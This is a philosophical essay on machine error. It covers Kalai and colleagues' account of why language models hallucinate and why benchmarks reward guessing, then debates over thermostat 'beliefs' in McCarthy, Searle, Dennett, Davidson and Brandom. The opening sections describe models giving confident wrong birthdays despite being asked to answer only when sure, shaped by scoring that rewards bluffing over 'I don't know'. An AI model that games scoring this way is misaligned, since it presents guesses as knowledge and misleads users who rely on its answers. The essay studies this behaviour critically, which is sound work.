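In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors. They told the model to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

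The table lists four functions one might attribute to the model, and how the answer "3 July" does by each.

| Possible function | What would give the model this function | How the answer "3 July" does |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing text in the way that the training text would continue | The first stage of training | Well: a date in the requested format is a likely continuation, and perhaps nothing in the training text pointed to a particular date |
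| Getting high scores in later training and in tests | The scoring rules | It earns no points, but guessing is still the best policy if a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know" |
| Serving the developer's purpose | The developer's plans and what it tells customers | Badly, if the developer wants people to rely on the answers |
| Serving the user's purpose | The user's request | Badly, because the user wanted the date only if the model knew it |

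The last two rows depend on who is involved. For example, a novelist who needs a birthday for a character would accept 3 July.

The data scientist Stephanie Kirmer chooses the function in the first row. Her example in *What Does It Mean When Machine Learning Makes a Mistake?* is a fluent paragraph explaining that the moon is made of green cheese. Kirmer says that the paragraph met the model's training goals and so isn't a mistake, though users will call it one. She contrasts this with a model that estimates house prices, where the developers and users know the goal and can measure how far an estimate was from the actual price. Developers of language models have explained the goal to users much less clearly, so users expect accuracy from a system trained to sound human.

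Kirmer is right that users often don't know what a model's training rewarded. But the paragraph about the moon may still be a failure, because the goal of training need not be the model's only purpose. A restaurant may train a cook by having him copy a famous chef's dishes. If one of those dishes makes a guest ill, it is still a failure, even if he copied it perfectly.

If a thing's history determines what it is for, as Millikan's theory holds, then a commercial language model has several functions. Training resembles natural selection, and the weights are as they are because earlier changes to them helped to predict text. Taken alone, training would seem to favour the first row on this theory too. But selection continues after training, as developers discard versions that do badly in tests and customers stop paying for models that give them useless answers.

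"The model failed" can be true by the user's standard and false by the standard of text prediction, and there is no need to decide which standard is the real one. A critic and an accountant may likewise disagree about whether a film was a success. Anyone who says that the model malfunctioned, in the narrow sense, is also claiming that something inside it did not work as it was supposed to.

### How successful training produces false answers

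Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect a model to give false birthdays even if its training went well and the training text contained no falsehoods. Their argument is about the base model, the model produced by the first stage of training, called pretraining.

They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model produces something from E. They then compare producing statements with a task that looks easier, which is to sort statements that already exist. Imagine a list in which half the statements come from the training text and the other half are random errors. Any language model can sort the list if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let m be the share of statements it sorts wrongly. For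 every base model,

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

So a model that cannot tell valid statements from errors will also produce errors, at about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, concerns the statements that the model's probabilities mark as valid. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives these statements and their total probability in the training distribution, the source of the training text.

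Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after pretraining. If the model gave these statements too much or too little probability in total, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, and training would normally have made such a simple improvement already. Similarly, a weather forecaster whose forecasts average a 40 per cent chance of rain, in a place where it rains on 20 per cent of days, can improve them by scaling them down, without learning any meteorology.

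For facts that follow no pattern, they derive a bound that needs only a count. Many texts mention Einstein's birthday, but someone else's may appear just once, perhaps in an obituary. Let s be the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, w the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N the number of training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

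err ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear once, w is 364 and N is 100 million, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points. The model's error rate on birthdays should then be at least 18 per cent minus δ. With only a million examples, the bound falls to about 8 per cent minus δ, so it is most informative for very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model (δ = 0) can have an error rate close to s, so the bound could not be much higher.

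Facts that appear only once in the training text matter, even though a model could memorize them, because they help estimate how many facts the model has not seen at all. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's notes belong to species noted only once, the next bird has about a one in five chance of belonging to a species not yet in the notes. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new. A base model that imitates such text will state birthdays for people it has no information about, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

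So the false birthday can occur even if nothing went wrong in training. A base model that avoided false answers about facts it could not learn would need a large δ, which would make it worse at predicting text.

This doesn't make false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never gives one. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It isn't a good model of language, but it meets a standard of truthfulness that a base model cannot.

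The bound also doesn't cover every false answer. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. The information was not missing, because spelling follows a pattern, and the related model DeepSeek-R1 found the single D after writing out the letters in its chain of thought. Kalai and colleagues attribute the false answers to a poor model, one less suited to the task, which is closer to the inadequate design that Floridi, Fresco and Primiero describe. A model may also repeat a popular falsehood from its training text, in which case the answer is false even though the model predicted the text accurately.

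The definition of a false statement also varies between mathematical treatments. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, so a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would be a hallucination, and a false one that it contains would not. The 2025 paper avoids this by assuming that all the training text is valid. Neither simplification is quite right for users, who care about the world rather than Wikipedia.

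### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues think false answers persist after this training because most tests reward guessing. They compare the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know someone's birthday should guess a date, because a 1 in 365 chance of a point is better than none. Under this scoring, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the student believes about the right answer.

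"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten well-known tests of language models. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests state how confident one should be before answering. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For someone who is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is

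p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is greater than 0 exactly when p is greater than t, because multiplying it by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t.

With a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Someone who is 80 per cent confident should answer, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but someone who is 60 per cent confident should not, because the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Without a penalty for wrong answers, it would be 0.6. The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which must be a mistake, because a penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at any confidence above two thirds.

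OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, illustrates the problem with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini would have scored −51 on a hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Even a penalty of a twentieth of a point would have put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. These scores are only an illustration, because the models might have answered differently if the instructions had mentioned a penalty.

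The argument about exams is mathematically sound, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" even though this lowers its score on public tests, and OpenAI evidently did so with gpt-5-thinking-mini. To find out how much the scoring matters, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but says they set the wrong incentives.

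The comparison also bears on whether software can misfunction as a type. The results of gpt-5-thinking-mini are some evidence that about two thirds of o4-mini's false answers were avoidable, with almost no loss of right answers. If so, and if false answers are an unwanted side effect, o4-mini misfunctions in the loose sense used by Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, even if every copy of it runs perfectly.

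### "Hallucination" or "bullshit"?

OpenAI and most other developers call these false answers hallucinations. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), philosophers at the University of Glasgow, think this is the wrong word and proposed "bullshit" instead in their article *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They defended their choice for a wider public in the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*.

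Their example of a real hallucination is Macbeth's vision of a dagger floating in front of him. Macbeth uses his eyes in the normal way, and they are usually reliable because of how they connect him to the world, but this time something has gone wrong. A chatbot's false answers, by contrast, come from the same process as its true ones, and they argue that this process aims only at text that sounds human. A false answer is therefore not a failure to represent the world, because the program "never tries to represent the world".

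Hicks, Humphries and Slater take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who contrasted the liar, who cares about the truth and wants to hide it, with the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. They conclude that a chatbot produces bullshit even when its statements are true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They are confident only that chatbots produce the soft kind, since they doubt that chatbots have intentions.

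The objection to "hallucination" is good, and the mathematics supports it. A base model does the same thing when it gives a wrong birthday as when it gives Einstein's correctly, but with less information. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but agree that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

The case for "bullshit" is weaker, because it relies on indifference to truth, which is ambiguous. The charge has to be that chatbots are indifferent by design, meaning that whether a statement is true makes no difference to whether the model produces it, except in so far as true statements sound more plausible. Merely not caring about truth isn't enough. If models care about nothing, they don't care about truth, but neither does a pocket calculator. Its designers built it to give right answers, so nobody thinks it is bullshitting when it shows 56 for 7 × 8.

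That is a fair description of a base model, but it fits less well when later training rewards accuracy. The *Scientific American* article mentions later training, but describes it as people judging whether the outputs are sensible speech. People's ratings can reward an answer for sounding right, but developers also use automatic checks that don't reward fluent wrong answers. Training with these checks changes the weights to favour whatever led to right answers. On Millikan's theory, giving right answers then becomes one of the model's functions, at least in the kinds of task that the checks covered. A model might have this function without having beliefs about its answers, just as the heart has the function of pumping without having beliefs.

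The SimpleQA figures are also evidence against complete indifference to truth. o4-mini was right about a quarter of the time. If gpt-5-thinking-mini would have done as well by answering every question, then withholding answers at random on 52 per cent of them would have left it with only about 12 per cent right. It got 22 per cent right, so most of the answers it withheld must have been ones that would have been wrong. The two models differ in other ways, and the figures come from the company that sells them, but a system whose output was unrelated to truth could not be so selective.

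The case for "bullshit" is stronger where training rewards accuracy but doesn't punish wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in written exams. A bluffing student presents a guess as knowledge, and so does a model that answers "3 July" when the user asked for the date only if it knew. But a student who wants marks will choose the answer most likely to be right, which takes some attention to the truth. Such answers give the reader no sign of how uncertain they are. "Bluff" would therefore describe them more accurately than "bullshit", although it too is a word for something people do.

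Hicks, Humphries and Slater think the choice of word matters in practice. They write in Scientific American that if people attribute agency to the programs, the blame for problems may shift away from users and programmers. They mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT for a legal brief in 2023 and got into trouble because some of the cases it cited did not exist. Saying that the program hallucinated makes the error sound like something that happened to the program and that nobody is responsible for, while calling the program a bullshit machine draws attention to the people who built it and the lawyer who relied on it.

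"Malfunction" can also mislead readers about blame, because it suggests that a part broke and the developer only has to repair it. If Floridi, Fresco and Primiero are right, no part broke, and the designers are responsible for what the program does. De Haas and Houkes would hesitate to blame the designers for everything, since perhaps no single person could have foreseen the result. And if tests that reward guessing encourage false answers, the people who write the tests and the companies that compete for high scores are partly responsible. None of this excuses the lawyer, who could have looked up the cases.

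## What has the thermostat been used to show?

A language model can give a false answer even when no part of it is broken, and much simpler devices can give false readings in the same way. A thermostat with a candle under it registers a hot room even when the room is cold. Engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have used such devices since the 1940s to argue about purpose, belief and error, and some have drawn opposite conclusions from the same example.

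### Purpose as the correction of errors

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, described purpose without mentioning thought. On their account, an object pursues a goal if its behaviour depends on the "margin of error" between it and the goal. A person reaching for a glass, for example, sees how far the hand still has to go and moves it accordingly. This is negative feedback, in which a signal about the remaining error corrects the object's behaviour.

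The article helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the field to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which had to work out from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between an actual and an intended state, in this case between the aircraft and the exploding shells. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote that it had become clear that energy did not matter and that what went around the circuit was information. The same description could therefore apply to a nervous system and a machine.

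A thermostat fits the cybernetic account of purpose well. The account explains how something that doesn't think can have a goal and correct errors, but an error in this sense is only a distance from the goal, and even a working thermostat registers one on a cold morning. A thermostat can be wrong only if one of its states represents how warm the room is, and the cybernetic account doesn't require that state to be a belief.

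### McCarthy's three beliefs

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. His example turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo or what its own beliefs are.

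McCarthy writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, B pairs readings below 19 with "The room is too cold", readings above 21 with "The room is too hot", and readings in between with "The room is OK". The people who describe the thermostat supply these sentences. The thermostat need not contain them in any form or understand the concept of being too cold.

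He thought it impossible to give one such definition of belief for all machines. Instead he listed criteria for judging a whole set of ascriptions. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change in a reasonable way as information comes in, and include obvious consequences of one another. The machine should, as far as possible, do what it believes will achieve its goals. There should also be few beliefs. Suppose that B₂ ascribes every belief that B₁ ascribes and some more:

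B₁(s, p) → B₂(s, p) for all s and p, but not conversely

If two ways of ascribing beliefs to a machine explain its behaviour and internal changes equally well, the one that ascribes fewer beliefs is better. A stone doesn't do anything, so it is best to ascribe no beliefs to it.

The thermostat meets most of these criteria. Its beliefs come from observation, lead to actions that serve its goal, and cannot conflict, because it never has two at once. But none of its beliefs leads to another. "There is no reasoning", remarks McCarthy, the best-known defender of thermostat beliefs. He therefore never claimed that a machine must reason to believe something false.

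McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He insisted on doing so partly to provoke people who regarded such talk as intellectually sloppy, and partly because it is easier to see what ascribing beliefs involves when the device is simple. He also saw a modest advantage in that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, whether they measure temperature with a metal strip, an electronic sensor or something else.

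The advantage is greater with complicated machines, especially when something goes wrong. McCarthy says people can often correct a fault by diagnosing it as a false belief, and then examining the program only enough to find how it represents the belief and what caused it. One of his examples is a time-sharing system, which divides a computer's time among many users. If it won't run a user's program, perhaps it believes that the user doesn't want to run it or has used up their quota. People can often test such hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works.

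In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a draft for *Psychology Today*, McCarthy gives the everyday example of a bank customer who says that the computer thinks she is overdrawn because it doesn't yet know about yesterday's deposit. This is a good explanation because it implies that nothing has broken and that the error should disappear once the bank records the deposit.

### The overheated house

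McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and another that kept the water hot by switching the furnace on and off. Once, when it was too hot upstairs, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat "mistakenly believed" that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold.

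Neither thermostat had made a mistake. A valve was stuck, so the controller couldn't turn off the water. The plumber came once to find the problem and again to replace the valve. In the meantime, the family would switch the whole system off until the house cooled, then let both floors warm up together.

McCarthy saw no reason to say the system knew it couldn't turn off the water, because nothing in it registered whether its commands had worked. He wanted a more advanced system that would know this and report it. In another draft, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he imagined a system that learns each family member's preferences and tries to find compromises. Someone in an uncomfortable room might suppose that the system has confused them with grandpa. They might also suppose that it is trying to do the right thing but can't because of a stuck valve, in which case it ought to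 complain.

In 1979, McCarthy also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace had been cut. He wanted to keep saying that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help someone repair it. He argued that people are entitled to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts.

The 1983 drafts add the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn customers against placing the control on a radiator, where it will "think" that the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold, or on a draughty window sill, where the opposite will happen. In both cases the control works perfectly but is in the wrong place. McCarthy thought that the manufacturer was right to use the word "think", since it helped customers get the most out of the blanket.

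### One room, five cases

To compare these problems, suppose a single room has a thermostat of McCarthy's design, the people in it want 20 degrees, and the dial is set to 20 in every case except the last.

| Case | The reading | What happens | What is broken | Who or what is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candle burns under the sensor while the room is at 17 degrees | 24, wrong about the room | The heating stays off | Nothing | The thermostat, if its state is a belief about the room |
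| The sensor reads 3 degrees high | Wrong by 3 degrees | The room stays between about 16 and 18 degrees | The sensor | The thermostat, if its state is a belief about the room |
| The heating valve is stuck open | Right | The room overheats although the thermostat signals "off" | The valve | Nobody and nothing |
| Somebody has cut the wire to the boiler | Right | The room gets cold although the thermostat calls for heat | The wire | Nobody and nothing |
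| Somebody turns the dial to 26, thinking that the room will then settle at 20 | Right | The room settles at about 26 degrees | Nothing | The person |

In the candle case, whether the reading is an error depends on what it is meant to indicate. It is correct for the air next to the sensor, which is at 24 degrees, but wrong for the room. It counts as an error because people install thermostats to respond to the room's temperature. The sensor that reads 3 degrees high is wrong even for the air touching it.

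The three beliefs McCarthy ascribes to a thermostat are not much help in finding a bad sensor. If the room is at 17 degrees and the sensor reads 20, a repairer learns from them only that the thermostat believes the room is OK. McCarthy suggested ascribing beliefs about the actual temperature if one wants to consider errors in the thermometer. A repairer who knows that the thermostat believes the room is at 20 degrees can check this against another thermometer and find the 3-degree error.

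If the valve sticks, it malfunctions and the heating system fails, but the thermostat does everything it is supposed to do. The cut wire is harder to describe, because one reason to call a state a belief is that it guides action, and once the wire is cut, the thermostat's state has no effect on the heating. McCarthy's distinction between a broken control system and a collection of parts depends on what the parts are supposed to do. The same metal strip would still bend in the cold on a scrap heap, but few people would say it knew the scrap heap was too cold.

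If the dial is in the wrong place, the person has made a mistake in Reason's sense, because the plan was wrong. McCarthy also considered ascribing to the thermostat a belief about what the temperature should be, so one could say that it falsely believes the room should be at 26 degrees. But it makes more sense to attribute the mistake to the person, because the dial is there for people to choose the temperature and the thermostat has no other information about what they want.

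As with computers, a false reading and a broken part can occur independently in a thermostat. A repairer told that "it mistakenly believes that the room is warm" would know to check the sensor and its surroundings instead of the pipes, but not whether to replace the sensor or blow out a nearby candle. "The reading is too high" would be just as helpful, so for a device this simple, talking about belief is convenient but unnecessary.

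### Searle's objection and McCarthy's reply

The philosopher John Searle singled out McCarthy's thermostat for criticism in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In the paper's Chinese room thought experiment, a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding any of them. Searle used it to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. He expected people to reply by pointing to ordinary talk about machines, such as saying that a door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell.

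Searle thought that such talk proves nothing. He wrote that people's tools are extensions of their purposes, so people find it natural to describe the tools metaphorically as having purposes and knowledge of their own. This also explains quite well why people say a stuck valve has failed, since somebody wanted it to close.

Searle also objected that McCarthy's view would be fatal to AI as a science of the mind. If the "hunk of metal on the wall", the telephone and the light switch all have beliefs in exactly the same sense as our spouses and children, then "the mind is everywhere". A science of the mind is supposed to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and it couldn't do so if thermostats had minds too. Searle said that it must be possible for real beliefs to be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. But he acknowledged that he gave no argument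 for his claim that thermostats have no beliefs, because he took it to be one of the facts from which the study of the mind starts.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him, since he had never claimed that all machinery has beliefs. In 1979 he wrote that having beliefs seems to be characteristic of most machines capable of solving problems, but Searle applied the word "most" to the other machines in the room. McCarthy noted that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. He also ascribed mental qualities one at a time. A thermostat with three beliefs has no language, reasoning or knowledge of itself, so a science of the mind would still have plenty to explain.

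McCarthy's example of a proper use of belief talk is telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child already knows how to fool people, and so understands at once that the thermostat will respond to the candle as it would to a hot room. But a description can be useful without being literally true, as when we tell a child what time the sun will go down, although the sun doesn't move around the earth. Searle could therefore accept everything McCarthy says about the child and still call the explanation a metaphor.

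McCarthy's other reply is an analogy with numbers. Nobody would need a number system if the only sets to count were empty or had one member, but the number system works best if it includes 0 and 1. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. In the other 1983 draft, he says excluding easy cases of mental qualities is like starting the numbers at two.

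The analogy is a good reply to people who object only that the thermostat is trivial, since theories often have trivial cases. It is less effective against Searle, who denies that thermostats and people are on the same scale. Mathematicians can check that 0 and 1 obey the same laws of addition as 17, but McCarthy's criteria for belief are much looser, as he acknowledges. A thermostat also has nothing that the criterion about consequences could apply to.

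He says that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when "someone's knowledge" of it is best expressed that way. A child's knowledge of the thermostat may be best expressed in terms of belief, but a heating engineer's is not. If having beliefs depended on this, his view would also have the awkward consequence that the same thermostat has beliefs for the child but not for the engineer.

### Dennett's enriched thermostat

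Daniel Dennett tried to avoid this consequence. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that the thing will behave as designed, so one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or chips.

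The intentional stance, which Dennett had already developed in *Intentional Systems* (1971), treats a thing as a rational agent. One works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. For example, one would predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room has reached the desired temperature.

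These stances help to distinguish the words for things going wrong. The design stance is enough to describe failures and malfunctions, because it includes the idea that a valve is supposed to close and a sensor is supposed to match the air around it. Dennett points out that predictions from the design stance go wrong if the thing is physically damaged, and McCarthy adds that repairing a broken alarm clock requires the physical stance. Only "mistake", if it means an error in a belief or plan, requires the intentional stance.

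Dennett's main claim is that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance really is a believer. This seems to count too many things as believers, since we can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this supposition adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose the belief and desire to fit.

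Unlike McCarthy's remark about someone's knowledge, this is not supposed to depend on who is predicting. Dennett found it intolerable that something might be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone. He argued that they would still miss something objective, because the broker could order the same shares with countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. One can see what these movements have in common only by describing them in terms of what the broker wants and believes.

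A heating engineer probably misses no such pattern in a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses the related condition that belief talk should unify behaviour that otherwise has no unity. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A particular thermostat, by contrast, always closes its switch by the same mechanism, so a mechanical explanation covers every case. McCarthy could answer that the three beliefs he attributes to thermostats unify those with different mechanisms. But the statement that they all switch the heating on when the temperature falls below the setting also unifies them, and it requires only the design stance.

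Dennett himself calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention for more than a moment. Even if one grants it half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. One can say only that it believes the A is too F or too G, where the letters are placeholders. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody attached it to different equipment, and the letters would then stand for something else.

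He then improves the thermostat step by step:

1. It gets an eye that can recognize shivering people, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are.
2. It gets some geography, so that it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December.
3. It gets more to do, such as choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

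With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without a change to its internal organization. A thermostat that detects shivering people and buys fuel would be little use for controlling the speed of a train. Its states come to fit heat, this room and this boiler much better than anything else. If it were moved to a different environment, its sensors would register the change and its states would change in response. Dennett thinks that at some point one can say it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

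The improved thermostat is also better able to detect an error because it has more than one source of information. When a candle is under its sensor, it can detect that people are shivering and complaining, which conflicts with the reading of 24 degrees. If it discounts the reading for this reason, it has corrected a false reading, whereas the original thermostat could only reduce the difference between a reading and a setting.

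A person's false beliefs are more like those of the improved thermostat. Dennett says that false beliefs need a special explanation and arise among true ones. Someone who falsely believes a snake is on a barstool also believes, truly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. When a candle makes the original thermostat register a hot room, the thermostat has no true beliefs around the false one. This is a reason to hesitate before calling the false belief a mistake, even for someone willing to say the thermostat has beliefs.

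### Which conclusion the example supports

What happened in McCarthy's house is evidence that talk about the beliefs of machines has content, although some people take the thermostat to show that such talk is empty. McCarthy considered two hypotheses about what a thermostat mistakenly believed, and the plumber's discovery about the valve counted against both. No discovery could have counted against empty hypotheses. Searle's claim that such talk is metaphorical is easier to defend, because a metaphor can also convey information that turns out to be false. For example, a person who says that a road is a car park is wrong if the traffic is moving.

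Others conclude that belief comes in degrees, with a little of it in the thermostat and much more in people. Dennett's improvements make this attractive, since there is no obvious step at which the device becomes a believer. But a gradual change doesn't show that there was already a little belief at the start, so the thermostat is compatible with degrees of belief but isn't good evidence for them. A single grain of sand is not a small heap, even though adding grains one at a time can make a heap and it may be impossible to say which grain completes it.

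The example much better supports the more modest conclusion that it can be useful to talk about a thing's errors even if the thing doesn't reason. People can find that a reading is 3 degrees too high or that a valve is stuck without settling whether thermostats have beliefs. McCarthy and Searle disagree on that question but could agree on every repair. Like the brakes and the traffic light, the thermostat is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only something that reasons can fail.

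The example is less decisive about mistakes. If McCarthy is right that the thermostat can have a false belief although it does no reasoning, then a mistake doesn't require reasoning either. Searle would reject the example because he denies that the thermostat has beliefs. A philosopher who thinks that a belief must be able to support other beliefs would reject it too. That philosopher could point out that, in Dennett's account, the additions to the thermostat are what give its states more occasions to serve as premises for further reasoning.

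## Does making a mistake require beliefs or reasons?

Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom argued that nothing can have a belief unless it has many beliefs that bear on one another. If they are right, McCarthy's thermostat has no beliefs, so it cannot make a mistake in the sense of believing something false. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan argued that a state can be false even if the thing that has it does no reasoning. An inaccurate thermostat reading is an error on either view. But if Davidson and Brandom are right, anyone who denies that language models reason must also deny that the models make mistakes.

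### Davidson on surprise

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that thought depends on language. He acknowledged in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) that many readers were not persuaded. That collection includes "Rational Animals", his second attempt at the argument.

"Rational Animals" discusses what looks like a plain example of an animal's mistake, which Davidson took from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm said that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asked whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe one of these things without the other, but Davidson found it hard to make sense of the question for a dog.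 He also doubted that the dog could believe something was a tree without having many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and burn.

These doubts suggest only that beliefs come in large numbers. To connect them with language, Davidson added an argument in two steps:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of a belief.
2. To have the concept of a belief, a creature must have language.

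Davidson's example for the first step is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. If one belief merely replaced another, the man might be startled but not surprised. To be surprised, he must notice the contrast between his old belief and his new one, and so believe that the old one was false. He therefore needs what Davidson calls the concept of objective truth, the idea that a belief can be true or false and that the facts do not depend on it. Davidson claims that having any single belief requires having many others, and that anything with those beliefs can be surprised in this way.

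For the second step, Davidson offers an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could tell which direction an object lies in, but would need a second viewpoint to tell how far away it is. He thought that a creature similarly gets the idea of an objective world by comparing its own responses to a thing with another creature's responses to the same thing. If the two usually match, each creature comes to expect the thing when it sees the other respond. Occasionally the expectation fails, which makes it possible to have the idea of getting something wrong. Davidson thought that only language lets two creatures compare what they believe, but he admitted that he did not know how to show this.

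The first step is open to doubt too. A creature's beliefs might change whenever its evidence changed, without it comparing the new belief with the old one. In *The Problem of Objectivity*, Davidson imagines a similar creature, which builds up a kind of map of its surroundings but doesn't realize that it is a map and could be inaccurate. He would not say that this creature has concepts. He says that an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken the poison for food, because the poison was simply the stimulus that made it eat. An observer may call this a mistake, but it is not one from the worm's point of view.

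This is partly a decision about words. Davidson says he would like to reserve "concept" for creatures that can make mistakes from their own point of view, and he admits that other people use the word more broadly. However one uses it, it is useful to distinguish being wrong from one's own point of view from being wrong from someone else's. The thermostat with a candle under it has no point of view of its own, so it is wrong only from the point of view of the people in the cold room.

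Davidson also denied that a useful description in terms of beliefs must be true. Someone who doesn't know how a heat-seeking missile works may have no better explanation of its path than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson thinks this person might be justified but would still be wrong, because the desire belongs to the people who built the missile to move as it does. Searle said much the same about tools in general.

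### What Brandom's parrot lacks

In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom compares a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red with a piece of iron, which rusts in wet places but not in dry ones, and a land mine, which explodes under anything above a certain weight. All three respond reliably to differences in their surroundings, but Brandom denies that any of them applies a concept. A person who says "That's red" is committed to the thing being coloured, cannot consistently add that it is green, and can defend the claim by pointing out that it is scarlet. For the parrot, the words have no such connections to other claims. Brandom concludes that a belief must be able to serve as both a premise and a conclusion.

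Suppose the parrot says "That's red" in front of a green wall. The trainer wanted it to say this only about red things, so the response is an error and a failure. On Brandom's account it is not a false belief, because the parrot has not claimed anything that the color of the wall could contradict. A person who says the same thing has made a claim, and once somebody points out that the wall is green, she must withdraw it or give a reason for keeping it. On this account, making a mistake therefore requires being able to give and ask for reasons.

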